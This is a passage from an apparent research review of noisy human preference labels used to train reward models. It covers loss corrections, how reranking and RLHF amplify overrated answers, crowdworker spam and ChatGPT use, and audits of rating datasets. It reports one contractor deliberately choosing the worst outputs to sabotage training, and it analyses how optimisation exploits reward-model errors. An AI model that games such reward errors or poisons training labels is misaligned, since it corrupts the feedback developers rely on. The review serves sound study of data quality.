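| Label smoothing | 0.8 × L(A) + 0.2 × L(B) | 0.59 | Stops at 1.39 |
| Corrected loss | 1.33 × L(A) − 0.33 × L(B) | 2.20 | Grows without limit, at an undiminished pull |
| Forward correction | −ln(0.6 × P + 0.2) | 2.20 | Grows without limit, but the pull fades |

The last column matters because a large neural network can memorise individual labels. Under the corrected loss, training keeps widening the score gap even for pairs the scorer already ranks with complete confidence, and the loss falls below zero without limit. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) notes that the corrected loss can be negative and suggests correcting for less noise than estimated. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) shows that smoothing can be safer for items with few labels, because if an item's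 only label is wrong, the corrected loss reinforces the mistake, whereas smoothing leaves the scorer less confident in it.

*To Smooth or Not?* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2021) shows that the corrected loss is equivalent to label smoothing with a negative rate. At a flip rate of 20%, the target for a label of A is 133% for A and −33% for B. Whether a positive or negative rate works better depends on how much smoothing would be best for clean labels, since some smoothing can help by curbing overconfidence. If targets of 80% and 20% are best for clean labels, ordinary training is best at a flip rate of 20%, because the flips already soften the labels by the right amount. Some smoothing still helps at lower flip rates, and a negative rate works better at higher ones.

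According to *Label Noise* (2023), forward correction usually performs slightly better than the corrected loss and is easier to implement. The paper also points out that flipped labels limit how low the average loss can go. If every pair has a clear winner and 20% of the labels flip at random, even a perfect forward-corrected scorer has an average loss of about 0.50. A training loss below that means the scorer is memorising flips.

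### A wrong flip rate

From an observed share q, a scorer trained with an assumed flip rate a infers a true preference of (q − a) / (1 − 2a). For q = 0.74, this gives:

| Assumed flip rate | Inferred preference for A | Score gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| 10% | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| 20% (correct) | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| 25% | 0.98 | 3.89 |
| 30% | 1.10 | No finite value |

An assumed rate that is too low corrects only part of the damage. One that is too high is more dangerous, because above 26% the formula requires a probability greater than 1 and training drives the gap towards infinity. Wei and colleagues observed this on a small classification dataset. With the right assumed rate, the average loss stayed between 0.19 and 0.22, close to the 0.18 for clean labels. When they corrected for 30% flips but the true rate was 10%, the average loss fell to about −62,000.

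The labels on one pair aren't enough to determine the flip rate. An observed share of 0.74 is consistent with p = 0.9 and 20% flips, p = 0.8 and 10% flips, or p = 0.74 and no flips. Very one-sided pairs do put an upper limit on a uniform flip rate, which can't exceed 3% if workers agree 97% of the time on the easiest pairs. Natarajan and colleagues treat the rate as known in their proofs and tune it by cross-validation in their experiments, as do Chowdhury and colleagues. Gold questions give a more direct estimate if workers make mistakes on them as often as on ordinary tasks.

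Correcting for the right average flip rate can still give the wrong gap for most items. Suppose p is 0.9 everywhere and workers flip no labels on easy pairs and 40% on hard ones, with equal numbers of each. Correcting for the average of 20% makes the gap infinite for easy pairs and only 0.55 for hard ones. With the workers who flip 60% of the labels on pairs in which the short answer is better, the average is again 20%, and the correction makes the reversed gap larger, from −0.32 to −0.55. The correction multiplies every pair's distance from 50% by the same factor, 1 / (1 − 2a), where a is the average flip rate, so it can never move a pair back to the right side of 50%.

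Nishimori and colleagues avoid the need for a flip rate by using symmetric losses, for which the losses for the two possible labels always add up to the same constant K. The expected loss after random flips is then

(1 − e) × L(A) + e × L(B) = (1 − 2e) × L(A) + e × K

With a symmetric loss, the scorer that minimises the loss on noisy labels also minimises the clean loss, for any error rate e below 50%. One such loss is 1 − P, where P is the probability that the scorer gives to the recorded choice. However, the size of the gap between scores no longer reflects the strength of the preference. For a single pair, the loss is lowest when the scorer is completely confident in A, whether the vote for A is 51 to 49 or 99 to 1. A symmetric loss also can't correct for pairs in which most labels are wrong.

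That would require a flip rate for each pair. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, train a small additional model to predict this rate from the lengths of the two answers, how predictable their wording is to the language model, and the scores. Their loss applies forward correction with the predicted rate instead of a fixed e. A label with a predicted rate of 50% has no effect, and a label with a higher rate counts as evidence for the answer it marked as worse. In their simulations, 40% of the labels were flipped depending on features like these. Under those conditions, a small model trained with robust DPO chose the better answer in only 48% of test pairs from one dataset.

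In principle, this method could correct the ranking of short answers that workers underrated. But the labels alone don't show whether a 42% share for the short answer comes from biased flips or from workers who really prefer the long one. Xu and colleagues prove that training converges on the right flip rates, but their proof assumes that the policy already predicts the true preferences. Without an outside check, such as a set of carefully verified pairs, the method could learn to reverse sincere labels.

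### Selection favours overrated answers

A scorer's average error is a poor predictor of its error on the answers that users see. Suppose a reranker picks the highest-scoring of eight equally good answers, and the scorer independently overrates or underrates each by one point with equal probability. The errors average zero, but the reranker picks an overrated answer unless the scorer underrates all eight, which has a 1 in 256 chance of happening.

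Usually the candidates also differ in quality. Suppose that quality and the scorer's errors are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. Errors then make up 0.25 / 1.25 = 20% of the variance in scores and, on average, 20% of the winner's apparent lead over a typical candidate. The highest-scoring of eight candidates appears to be 1.59 above average, but its true quality is 1.27 above average. With 100 candidates, the overrating grows from 0.32 to 0.56, but the winner's true quality also rises, to 2.24 above average.

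Random flips increase the share of the winner's lead that comes from error. If 20% of the labels flip and the number of labels stays the same, true gaps shrink to roughly 0.6 times their size, while chance errors stay about as large. The errors' standard deviation relative to that of quality rises from 0.5 to 0.83, and their share of the winner's lead doubles to 41%. The best-scored of eight is then only 1.09 standard deviations better than average, compared with 1.42 with a perfect scorer. Reranking still helps, and 2.8 times as many labels would restore the result obtained without flips.

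When label errors are systematic, choosing from more candidates can make the outcome worse. Suppose that 5% of a system's answers about the Moon contain an impressive falsehood, such as the claim that its far side is permanently dark, and that biased labels have trained the scorer to rank these answers above all others. Without a reranker, users see the falsehood 5% of the time. With one, they see it whenever at least one of the n candidates contains it. The probability of this is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 34% for eight candidates and 81% for 32.

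Training a policy against a reward model also favours overrated answers. A common training method seeks high scores but penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point, with a setting β for the strength of the penalty. Chowdhury and colleagues give the ideal result of this process:

new probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × exp(score / β)

If the reward model overrates an answer by 1 point and β is 0.25, the answer's odds relative to an equally good one grow by a factor of exp(4), or about 55. A type of falsehood overrated by this much would go from 5% of answers to 74%. *Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) notes that a reliable reward requires a reliable way to extract it from potentially noisy preferences.

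The formula also shows that shrunken gaps affect rerankers and policies differently. A reranker uses only the order of the scores, so halving every gap doesn't change its output. Halving every gap has the same effect on a policy as doubling β, which keeps the policy closer to its starting point. The developer can offset this by lowering β, but that also gives the reward model's errors more influence.

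### Enough data, a capable model and one true order

These results describe what a scorer learns with enough data, but real training often has one label per pair and stops after a limited number of steps. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li analyse this limited training without assuming convergence. They find that the amount of data needed rises sharply when noise is heavy or when preferred and rejected answers are hard to tell apart.

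The scorer must also be able to represent the truth. The main guarantee for robust DPO applies to a simplified policy that amounts to training only the last layer of a language model. For a full neural network, the bound by Chowdhury and colleagues has a term that does not shrink with more data. The guarantee also assumes that the starting policy's answers vary in every relevant way, because labels can't teach a preference for something that never appears. A scorer that can't check facts about the Moon will rely on whatever clues it can detect, such as length or tone. Even purely random noise can harm a model that is too limited. Natarajan and colleagues cite a 2010 proof by Long and Servedio that a broad class of boosting methods, which combine many simple classifiers, is inherently ill-suited to random label noise.

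Finally, like the aggregation models, the theory assumes one true order, which may not exist. Nishimori and colleagues, for example, show that a policy will improve on its starting point if the reward model it is trained on ranks every pair correctly, even if the gaps between the scores are wrong. But workers' preferences may not add up to any ranking. Suppose a third of workers rank three answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two thirds of them prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Bradley-Terry training gives all three answers the same score, although every worker has a consistent ranking. Even where an order exists, correcting for wrong labels can remove sincere disagreement. If a developer assumes that 31% of labels are flips, the corrected loss trains the model as if a 69-to-31 vote were unanimous.

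## Studies of how crowdworkers behave

Formulas for weighting or correcting labels use workers' error rates but don't explain why workers make errors. Some researchers have studied the causes by watching people do paid tasks online, and some contractors have described their own habits to journalists. Most of the research concerns surveys and short writing tasks, because carelessness is easier to detect in a nonsense paragraph than in a choice between answers.

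### Types of careless and dishonest work

In *Understanding Malicious Behavior in Crowdsourcing Platforms*, Gadiraju, Kawase and colleagues (2015) gave a 34-question survey to 1,000 workers on CrowdFlower, a platform that passed tasks on to several other crowdwork sites. Each worker received $0.20 regardless of their answers and had no time limit. The survey included two attention checks, simple questions with an obvious answer, and 432 workers failed at least one of them. Of the 568 who passed both, only 335 gave flawless answers to everything else. Five experts sorted the other 665 workers into types, and 166 of them fitted two types.

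| Type | Behaviour | Frequency | Nearest cause of bad ratings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast deceivers | Typed gibberish or pasted the same text into several boxes | Nearly 60% of the 432 who failed a check | Spammer |
| Rule breakers | Ignored part of an instruction, for example by giving fewer than the five keywords required | About 65% of the 233 who passed both checks but gave faulty answers | Error |
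| Smart deceivers | Gave meaningless answers in the right format, such as "one, two, three" as keywords | About 13% of the 665 | Spammer who avoids detection |
| Gold standard preys | Gave sensible answers but slipped on a check | Over 6% | A momentary lapse |
| Ineligible workers | Took part without meeting the stated conditions | About 2.5% | None, since the answers may be sincere |

Gadiraju and colleagues call most of this behaviour "malicious", though not that of the gold standard preys. But few of these workers seem to have cared about the survey's result. Most apparently wanted the fee for little effort, which makes them spammers or careless workers rather than malicious raters. Gadiraju and colleagues acknowledge that one can't infer workers' intentions from their answers alone. The survey was in English and India supplied by far the most workers, so some rule breakers may have misunderstood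 an instruction.

Smart deceivers cause the most trouble for clients who rely on checks. They made up over a fifth of the 233 workers who passed both checks but gave faulty answers, or about 8% of everyone who passed. They took longer than the fast deceivers, so a minimum completion time would miss many of them. A client who rejects everyone who fails a check also loses the usable answers of the gold standard preys.

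Bad work usually started early. Of the 432 workers who failed a check, 233 gave an unacceptable answer to the first open-ended question, and almost 40% of the others gave one to the second. Nearly all of this second group gave at least one more bad answer later. Answers also got worse as questions demanded more effort. Workers could easily give the title of a recent task, but describing it took more thought. Since everyone saw the questions in the same order, fatigue could explain part of the decline.

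### Shared accounts and habitual answers

In 2018, researchers using Mechanical Turk noticed a surge of random answers, many from accounts that seemed to share a location. Press reports blamed bots. In *A Front Row Seat to the Data Quality Crisis in Online Research*, Moss describes how his employer, CloudResearch, tested that explanation. The company compared workers who hid their location behind about sixty known server farms with everyone else. The hidden workers gave bad data on every measure, but they all passed the bot tests. Almost all of them failed questions about American life, such as one asking them to name the vegetable Americans call an eggplant. CloudResearch concluded that they were people outside the United States.

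The company later interviewed hundreds of suspect participants by video. On his first call, Moss met several men taking surveys in a room full of computers. He excluded that participant from the next day's interview, but the same men appeared again. Another interviewee explained that several members of a household shared one account, and some Americans rented their accounts to people abroad. A client who pays for three independent votes may therefore get all three from people working together.

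Many interviewees knew little English and tended to answer "yes" to any question, even about impossible things. This distorts results most when the true answer is rarely "yes". Suppose 1% of a chatbot's answers contain dangerous advice, and 4% of raters mark every answer as dangerous while the rest are always right. About 80% of the "dangerous" labels will be false. Moss cites a US government survey from the Covid-19 pandemic in which 4% of adults reported drinking or gargling household cleaners. When CloudResearch repeated the survey, only participants who failed attention checks reported drinking bleach.

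Moss reports that 65,000 of about 165,000 vetted Mechanical Turk participants, or 39%, gave junk data. CloudResearch sells screening, so it has an interest in a high figure. The figure also counts accounts rather than people, so one person with ten accounts counts ten times. The industry group Case for Quality excluded between 32% and 43% of survey participants in four comparisons, which suggests the problem is not limited to Mechanical Turk.

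### Language-model use on Mechanical Turk in 2023

With ChatGPT, crowdworkers could submit bad work that looked good. *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) gives the first careful estimate of how many workers used it. Around 1 June 2023, the researchers asked workers on Mechanical Turk to condense a medical paper's abstract from about 400 words to about 100. They chose this task because it is tedious for a person and easy for a language model. They used 16 abstracts and paid $1 per summary, for an estimated four minutes of work. They received 48 summaries from 44 workers and kept 46 after removing duplicates.

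GPTZero, an off-the-shelf detector, recognised only six of ten summaries that the researchers had generated with ChatGPT, so they trained their own classifier. For human writing, they used 16 abstracts and 128 worker-written summaries from an earlier study, done before ChatGPT existed. For machine writing, they gave ChatGPT the task's instructions and collected 320 summaries. The classifier was right on 99% of summaries left out of its training data, and on 97% when the abstracts were left out too.

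The classifier attributed 21 of the 46 new summaries (46%) to a language model at a probability threshold of 50%, and 15 (33%) at a threshold of 98%. This is the source of the widely quoted range of 33% to 46%. Because there were only 46 summaries, the statistical uncertainty is wider than that range. The 95% confidence intervals are 31% to 61% at the 50% threshold and 20% to 45% at the 98% threshold.

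The researchers also recorded every keystroke, which they did not give to the classifier. Workers had pasted text into 41 of the summaries and typed the other five from start to finish. The classifier labeled all five as human-written, but this is weak evidence of its accuracy, because a classifier that wrongly flagged a quarter of human summaries would still get all five right 24% of the time. The pasted text is better evidence. Many workers had pasted passages from the abstract itself, which doesn't require a language model. But 13 pasted summaries had little text in common with the abstract, and the classifier flagged ten of them at the strict threshold. ChatGPT is the most likely source of this text.

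### Prevention on Prolific in 2023

The same group, joined by colleagues at Microsoft and Prolific, a platform that specialises in research participants, repeated the task on Prolific. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) reports a first experiment on 3 July 2023 with 168 workers, who were given no instructions about language models. Three ways of counting gave estimates of language model use between 33% and 35%.

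On 23 July, the researchers randomly divided another 720 workers among nine versions of the task. They directly asked some workers not to use language models, indirectly discouraged others by asking them to summarise "in your own words", and gave the rest neither request. They also made cheating harder for some workers by showing the abstract as an image or disabling copy and paste. The table shows the estimated share of machine-written summaries.

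| | No obstacle | Abstract shown as an image | Copy and paste disabled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect request | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Directly asking workers not to use language models lowered the share of summaries that appeared to be machine-written by about 6 percentage points on average. The indirect request lowered it by only about 2 points, which could easily be chance. Each obstacle to using a model lowered it by about 7 points. The best combinations of request and obstacle cut language-model use by more than 40%, but nearly one summary in six still appeared to be machine-written.

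Asking workers afterwards whether they had used a language model was unreliable. Of the 31 workers who had finished implausibly fast or pasted in remnants of ChatGPT's web page, which is strong evidence of language-model use, only 11 admitted it. Obstacles to using language models, such as disabled pasting, can also hide the evidence, because a worker who retypes ChatGPT's answer leaves no paste in the log.

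Machine-written summaries did better on one measure, keeping 40% of the abstract's essential keywords, compared with 31% for human ones. A client who only wants good summaries may not mind workers using a model, although asking the model directly would probably be cheaper. The machine-written summaries were also much more alike, with a similarity score of 46% against 27%. Among summaries classified as human, a direct request not to use language models reduced keyword retention by 6.2%. Perhaps some workers had been using a model undetected and stopped when asked.

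These numbers come from writing tasks. If a client pays a worker to choose between two answers and the worker asks a chatbot, the client receives the chatbot's preference as a single click, with no wording to analyse. Workers might use chatbots less for such tasks, because clicking is already quick, or more, because chatbot use is harder to detect.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

*A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) describes a survey about drones and privacy, run in July and August 2025 with 250 participants on Prolific and Mechanical Turk. Xu and Malkin logged keystrokes, pasting and switches between browser tabs. They suspected language-model use in under 10% of responses on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk. Every participant had an approval rate above 98%, so a good record with previous clients offered little protection.

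Xu and Malkin could not confirm which answers a model had written, and pasting, one of their main signals, can have innocent causes. But false alarms alone are unlikely to explain such a large difference between the platforms. The low figure for Prolific doesn't show that language-model use there had fallen since 2023. Giving an opinion about drones for five minutes is less tedious than summarising medical research, so workers had less reason to cheat. In a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, 34% of Prolific participants said they used language models for open-ended questions.

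Attempts to prevent language-model use again had mixed results. On Prolific, Xu and Malkin found no language-model use among the 50 participants they asked to avoid AI, but the rate without the request was so low that chance could account for the difference. On Mechanical Turk, disabling copy and paste led to worse data. No participant used a browser agent, a program that can fill in a whole web survey by itself. Such agents became widely available only after the survey, so this finding may be out of date. In Xu and Malkin's own tests, agents often identified themselves as AI and refused to answer surveys meant for people.

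For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free text from crowdworkers, 44 had observed language-model use. Among those with more than five years' experience the figure was 60%, which may mean that newer researchers miss some cases. These are shares of researchers who noticed at least one case, so they are weak evidence of how many workers use language models. Six of the 44 had kept the suspect text in their data without marking it. Nine of the 155 respondents admitted using generative AI to fill in parts of the survey.

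### Contractors on OpenAI projects

Similar problems have appeared among the vetted contractors who replaced much of the open crowd. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media on 22 September, draws on internal documents and interviews with three contractors. According to one document, OpenAI projects can include more than 10,000 contractors. Their work includes rating and criticising ChatGPT's replies to real users, which Cox had described a week earlier in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*. Two of the three contractors said that people had been removed for using AI, and one of them called it practically the only offence that leads to immediate removal. Another person shared what they said was their own termination letter, which cited the "authenticity" of their work.

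Some contractors review the work of others for signs of AI use, including repetitive wording, too many dashes and very fast completion. Their instructions forbid AI detectors as unreliable and require them to judge the overall pattern. They must not tell suspected workers which signs they noticed, since that would teach people how to hide AI use, but this also makes it hard for wrongly accused workers to defend themselves. Mistakes seem likely, since people recognised machine-written text only slightly more often than chance in a study by Fiedler and Döpke, cited by Xu and Malkin. When a worker submits only a rating, reviewers have only its speed to go on.

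A fourth contractor, who had worked on models for several companies, told Cox that they either chose at random or picked the worst output to sabotage training. The first habit makes this person a spammer and the second a malicious rater. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, since hundreds of others were rating too. A lone saboteur would indeed have little effect. If one rater in 200 reverses every label and pairs are assigned at random, the flip rate is 0.5% and the majority's lead over an even split shrinks by 1%. The damage would be greater if many raters did the same or if they all targeted one topic.

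These accounts come from a handful of anonymous people, one of whom said "tons" of colleagues were caught, so they can't establish how common the behaviour is. They also don't show how much it changed a trained model, because reviewers may have removed the bad labels before training, or other raters may have outvoted them. To measure the effect, a developer would have to train the same model with and without the suspect labels, which none of the studies of workers' behaviour did.

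The most extreme worry is model collapse, in which models trained on machine-written text lose variety and get worse. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* notes that the 404 Media article does not prove that this happened at OpenAI. In HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, Mark Lee of the University of Birmingham considers collapse a worst case that probably isn't happening, because even 10% human data would prevent it. Even if he is right about text, 10% human ratings might not be enough, because a reward model trained on ratings that are 90% from a chatbot would mostly learn the chatbot's preferences.

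### Pay, time and instructions

Workers who use chatbots to train AI systems often blame their working conditions. HuffPost Greece summarises interviews that New Scientist conducted with such workers. One worker, under the name Alice, argued that companies that want good data should offer good contracts instead of very low pay and projects that end without warning. She felt no guilt and thought that only the most careless get caught. Another, Carol, first used a language model to check her work against the client's guidelines, because she was terrified of losing her income. She then found it easier to run everything through the model. Her fear of failing quality control seems to have led her to rely on the model, which quality control is meant to prevent.

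Raters of Google's AI products complain mainly about time pressure. Casilli's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* reprints a Guardian report about contractors employed through the firm GlobalLogic. One had to complete dozens of tasks a day within ten minutes each and described panic attacks. Slashdot reports that a worker at another contractor, Appen, wrote to the US Congress in May 2023 that the pace imposed on raters would make Google's chatbot Bard "faulty" and "dangerous". A journalist who rated chatbot conversations for Outlier, at $17 to $20 an hour on most projects, was more content and told Nieman Lab that the income was "incredibly helpful".

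The companies hold others responsible. Mercor, which employed two of Cox's sources, told him that its contracts strictly prohibit language models and that it immediately removes experts when it confirms a violation. Google says GlobalLogic is responsible for its employees' working conditions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google terminates 200 AI contractors*. Neither statement contradicts Alice and Carol's explanation of why workers use language models despite the risk of removal.

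Experiments give less support to the idea that higher pay alone would help. Gadiraju and colleagues cite research by Mason and colleagues in which higher pay increased the quantity of crowd work but not its quality. That research did not test the effect of job security, which Alice and Carol also complained about. Some OpenAI assignments reportedly pay more than $50 an hour, but it isn't known whether contractors at that rate use AI less.

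Many workers in Gadiraju and colleagues' survey did poor work even though they had unlimited time. The 686 who left feedback rated the instructions 4.1 out of 5 on average and the pay 3.8, yet 43% of all participants failed a simple check. These ratings may be unreliable, since people who click carelessly through a survey may rate it carelessly too. The survey also doesn't show that time limits are harmless, because nobody worked under one. Xu and Malkin found that doubling both a survey's length, from five minutes to ten, and its pay had little effect on language-model use, but lengthening a task is different from tightening its deadline.

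The evidence about instructions is somewhat better because the Prolific experiment assigned its wording at random. An explicit request not to use language models worked better than a vague one. However, the experiment tested only one prohibition, whereas raters of chatbot answers may have to apply long guidelines about accuracy, tone and safety. To test the complaint about short time limits in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, a vendor could randomly assign raters different limits and compare their errors on gold questions.

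## Audits of published rating datasets

The misconduct described above makes it likely that published rating datasets contain wrong labels, but it doesn't show how many. An auditor usually has only the finished file. One way to check it is to compare different raters' labels for the same item, and another is to compare one rater's answers to a repeated question. An expert or a model can also judge the items again. The same fault can be obvious to one method and invisible to another:

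| Source of the labels | Agreement between raters | Agreement of one rater with themselves | Check by an expert | Check by a model trained on the labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random clicking | Low | Low | Many mismatches | Many mismatches |
| A careful minority with its own standard | Low | High | Depends on the expert's standard | Many mismatches |
| A shared trust in confident answers | High | High | Many mismatches | Few mismatches |

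### Agreement between raters

People who judge language-model output often disagree. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, cite agreement rates of 76% for comparisons of summaries and 73% for answers to general instructions. An agreement rate implies an error rate if every pair has one right answer and raters err independently. Two raters with error rate e agree when both are right or both are wrong:

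agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

By this formula, 73% agreement means 16% of individual labels are wrong. The true error rate could be zero if careful raters have different tastes, or well above 16% if raters share a bias.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, tried to find out which explanation fits. They obtained the individual ratings behind two datasets whose publishers had released only combined labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 preference pairs with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five raters each. A pair counted as divergent if raters preferred different answers and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs were divergent, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2.

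The researchers then read samples of divergent pairs and noted possible causes of the disagreement, often several for one pair. They listed answer length for 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, unclear prompts for 20% and 22%, and factual errors or garbled text in an answer for 14% and 24%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from personal preference, not from rating mistakes.

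That conclusion is somewhat stronger than the evidence supports, because the categories describe how the two answers differ, not why a rater chose one. If one answer has 356 words and the other 53, length could plausibly explain a split vote, but a split caused by a rater clicking at random would go into the same category.

Workers' written reasons for their ratings are better evidence. In *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments* (Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues, 2023), eight carefully screened Mechanical Turk workers judged whether answers to questions about news articles were complete. Five workers judged each answer and explained their choice. Their kappa for "complete" against "incomplete" was only 0.33, which corresponds to a raw agreement of about 70% because about two thirds of all labels were "complete". The explanations showed that workers sometimes noticed the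 same missing sentences but disagreed about whether the gap was minor or major. In those cases, the workers had read the answer properly and differed only in how they used the scale.

### Noise estimates from a model

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, give separate noise estimates for five well-known datasets:

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Items | Flagged items | Estimated noise |
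| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 118,251 | 1,702 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 1,013 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 97,816 | 5,957 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 125,334 | 39.0% |
| SHP | Reddit users' votes | 355,456 | 169,809 | 47.8% |

Pan and colleagues computed the estimates with Cleanlab, an open-source program for finding label errors. They did not use the training method the paper proposes, which is based on optimal transport, a way of matching two distributions with the least total movement.

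Cleanlab uses a classifier trained to predict the labels and applied to items it has not seen. For each label, it averages the classifier's probability for that label over the items that carry it, and uses this average as a threshold. It treats a recorded label as suspect if the classifier's probability for a different label reaches that other label's threshold. The noise estimate is roughly the share of suspect labels among the items about which the classifier is confident.

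A suspect label is therefore one that the classifier would not have predicted, and rater error is only one possible cause. Another is how researchers prepare the data. For HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, Pan and colleagues split numerical scores at the median into "high" and "low". The PKU-SafeRLHF score measured the severity of harm, and a classifier can probably tell harmless answers from harmful ones quite easily.

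Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset contains preference pairs without scores, but Pan and colleagues' method works on single answers. The dataset's training set has 160,800 pairs and the table lists 321,600 items, exactly twice as many, so Pan and colleagues probably labelled each chosen answer "good" and each rejected answer "bad". Labelling answers this way discards the comparison, and an excellent answer that lost to a slightly better one counts as bad.

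Such a conversion creates apparent noise even if every worker is always right. If the answers in each pair are drawn at random from the whole range of quality, an answer that is better than a share u of the others wins its comparison with probability u. A classifier that predicts this probability exactly will still contradict 25% of the labels, because some good answers are paired with better ones and some bad answers with worse ones. Cleanlab would set its threshold at 2/3 for both labels and estimate the noise at 17%.

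The estimate rises towards 50% when the two answers in each pair are about equally good, because seeing only one answer then gives almost no information about whether it won. Shen and colleagues found that HH-RLHF has many more pairs of similar answers than UltraFeedback, so much of the 39% could come from the format.

The 48% for SHP, the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, is close to what coin flips would produce, but it is not evidence about crowdworkers. SHP pairs Reddit comments and treats the one with more votes as preferred. Nobody paid the voters or gave them instructions, and they may upvote a joke as readily as good advice.

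Low estimates of the error rate do not guarantee correct labels either. If raters usually prefer a long answer to a better short one, the classifier learns to predict the long one, and Cleanlab may then flag the labels of the few raters who chose correctly. An estimate of 1.4% means that the labels follow a pattern the classifier can learn, which could be a shared bias.

Shen and colleagues compared datasets by deliberately flipping labels and training reward models on the result. As they flipped more labels, predictions moved faster towards 50% for models trained on HH-RLHF and LMSYS (votes from a public chatbot-comparison site) than for models trained on two other datasets. They suggest that HH-RLHF may have been noisier to begin with. That is plausible, but a dataset with many close calls would behave the same way. Experts would have to relabel a random sample of pairs to distinguish the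 two explanations.

### Expert checks and confident answers

An expert can find errors that raters share. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) recruited native English speakers with perfect approval records on Prolific to evaluate news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides generated by models. One group gave each output an overall score from 1 to 5, and another marked specific faults, such as factual errors, repetition or a refusal to answer.

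Refusals lowered the overall score the most. Factual errors and contradictions of the source text lowered it much less. A model trained to predict these scores would therefore penalize refusals more heavily than inaccuracies.

The workers were paying attention: when the researchers tested them by showing an answer that belonged to a different prompt, they rated it below the other answer more than 97% of the time. But they also marked more factual errors in these misplaced answers, even though changing the prompt doesn't change whether an answer's statements are true. Their low opinion of the answer seems to have influenced their judgment of its facts. Zhang and colleagues cite a result that raters' judgments of correctness and overall quality agree almost perfectly. Raters may therefore value correctness highly, or they may assume that an answer they like is correct.

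In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues instructed the models to write either confidently or hesitantly, and in simple or complex language. Workers did not see these instructions. Because the instructions could change how many errors the models made, the researchers themselves checked 300 examples for each type of error.

Workers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was widest for confident answers. Workers marked more factual errors in hesitant answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers marked fewer, apparently because hesitant answers were shorter and made fewer claims. Complex language had no clear effect on how many factual errors workers reported, although the researchers found fewer in complex answers.

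The researchers admit that their own labels are not strictly unbiased, since they designed the experiment and could presumably recognise confident answers while checking them. But their expectations don't easily explain why workers became more suspicious of answers with fewer errors. The correlation of 0.68 between confidence and overall score is weaker evidence, since good answers may sound more confident.

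The evidence about length is more mixed. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research in which raters favoured longer answers on average, but their own samples show that raters often disagree about the right length. A preference for detail becomes an error if the rater overlooks a false sentence because the answer is long, and the samples don't show how often that happens. Hosking and colleagues could not test whether raters overvalue fluent language, because fewer than 1% of the outputs contained grammar or spelling mistakes.

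### Repeated questions to the same rater

Hosking and colleagues assume that workers have opinions about the answers they rate. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question this in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses human judgments to train a policy.) The paper draws on survey research going back to Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Converse concluded that these people had no real opinion and answered anyway.

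Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in two datasets. In PRISM, people rated answers from their own conversations with language models. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 Prolific workers rated the same 150 prompts for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 100.

The first analysis used software to find pairs of similar items that the same person had rated. It counted a pair as inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points. By this count, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent.

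Neither percentage is a good estimate of rater error. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM had identical answers, and a rater may reasonably give different answers different scores. The PRISM rate was 55% in a robustness check that used the same similarity threshold but a pool of about 44,000 pairs, so the result depends heavily on which pairs are included.

The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts. In four of them, the researchers considered one prompt more harmful than the other. In about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases, a worker scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher, which agrees with the researchers' own judgment. With stricter definitions that allow for such differences, the rate of strong inconsistency falls from 36% to 12%.

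Exact repeats are more convincing evidence of inconsistent rating. In PRISM, the researchers found 44 cases in which a person scored the same answer, from the same model to the same prompt, at least 15 points apart. One person rated a friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another rated a correct explanation of the rules for burying a geocache at 89 and later at 15. A third rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and 54.

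Of the 44 inconsistent cases, the researchers classified 25 as "non-attitudes", meaning that the rater had no preference to report. They attributed another 14 to preferences that the rater made up on the spot, depending on what came to mind. These labels rest largely on the researchers' judgment of the content. For example, they classified a greeting as a non-attitude because they could not imagine anyone having a stable view of it. The 44 cases also can't show how common self-contradiction is, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent.

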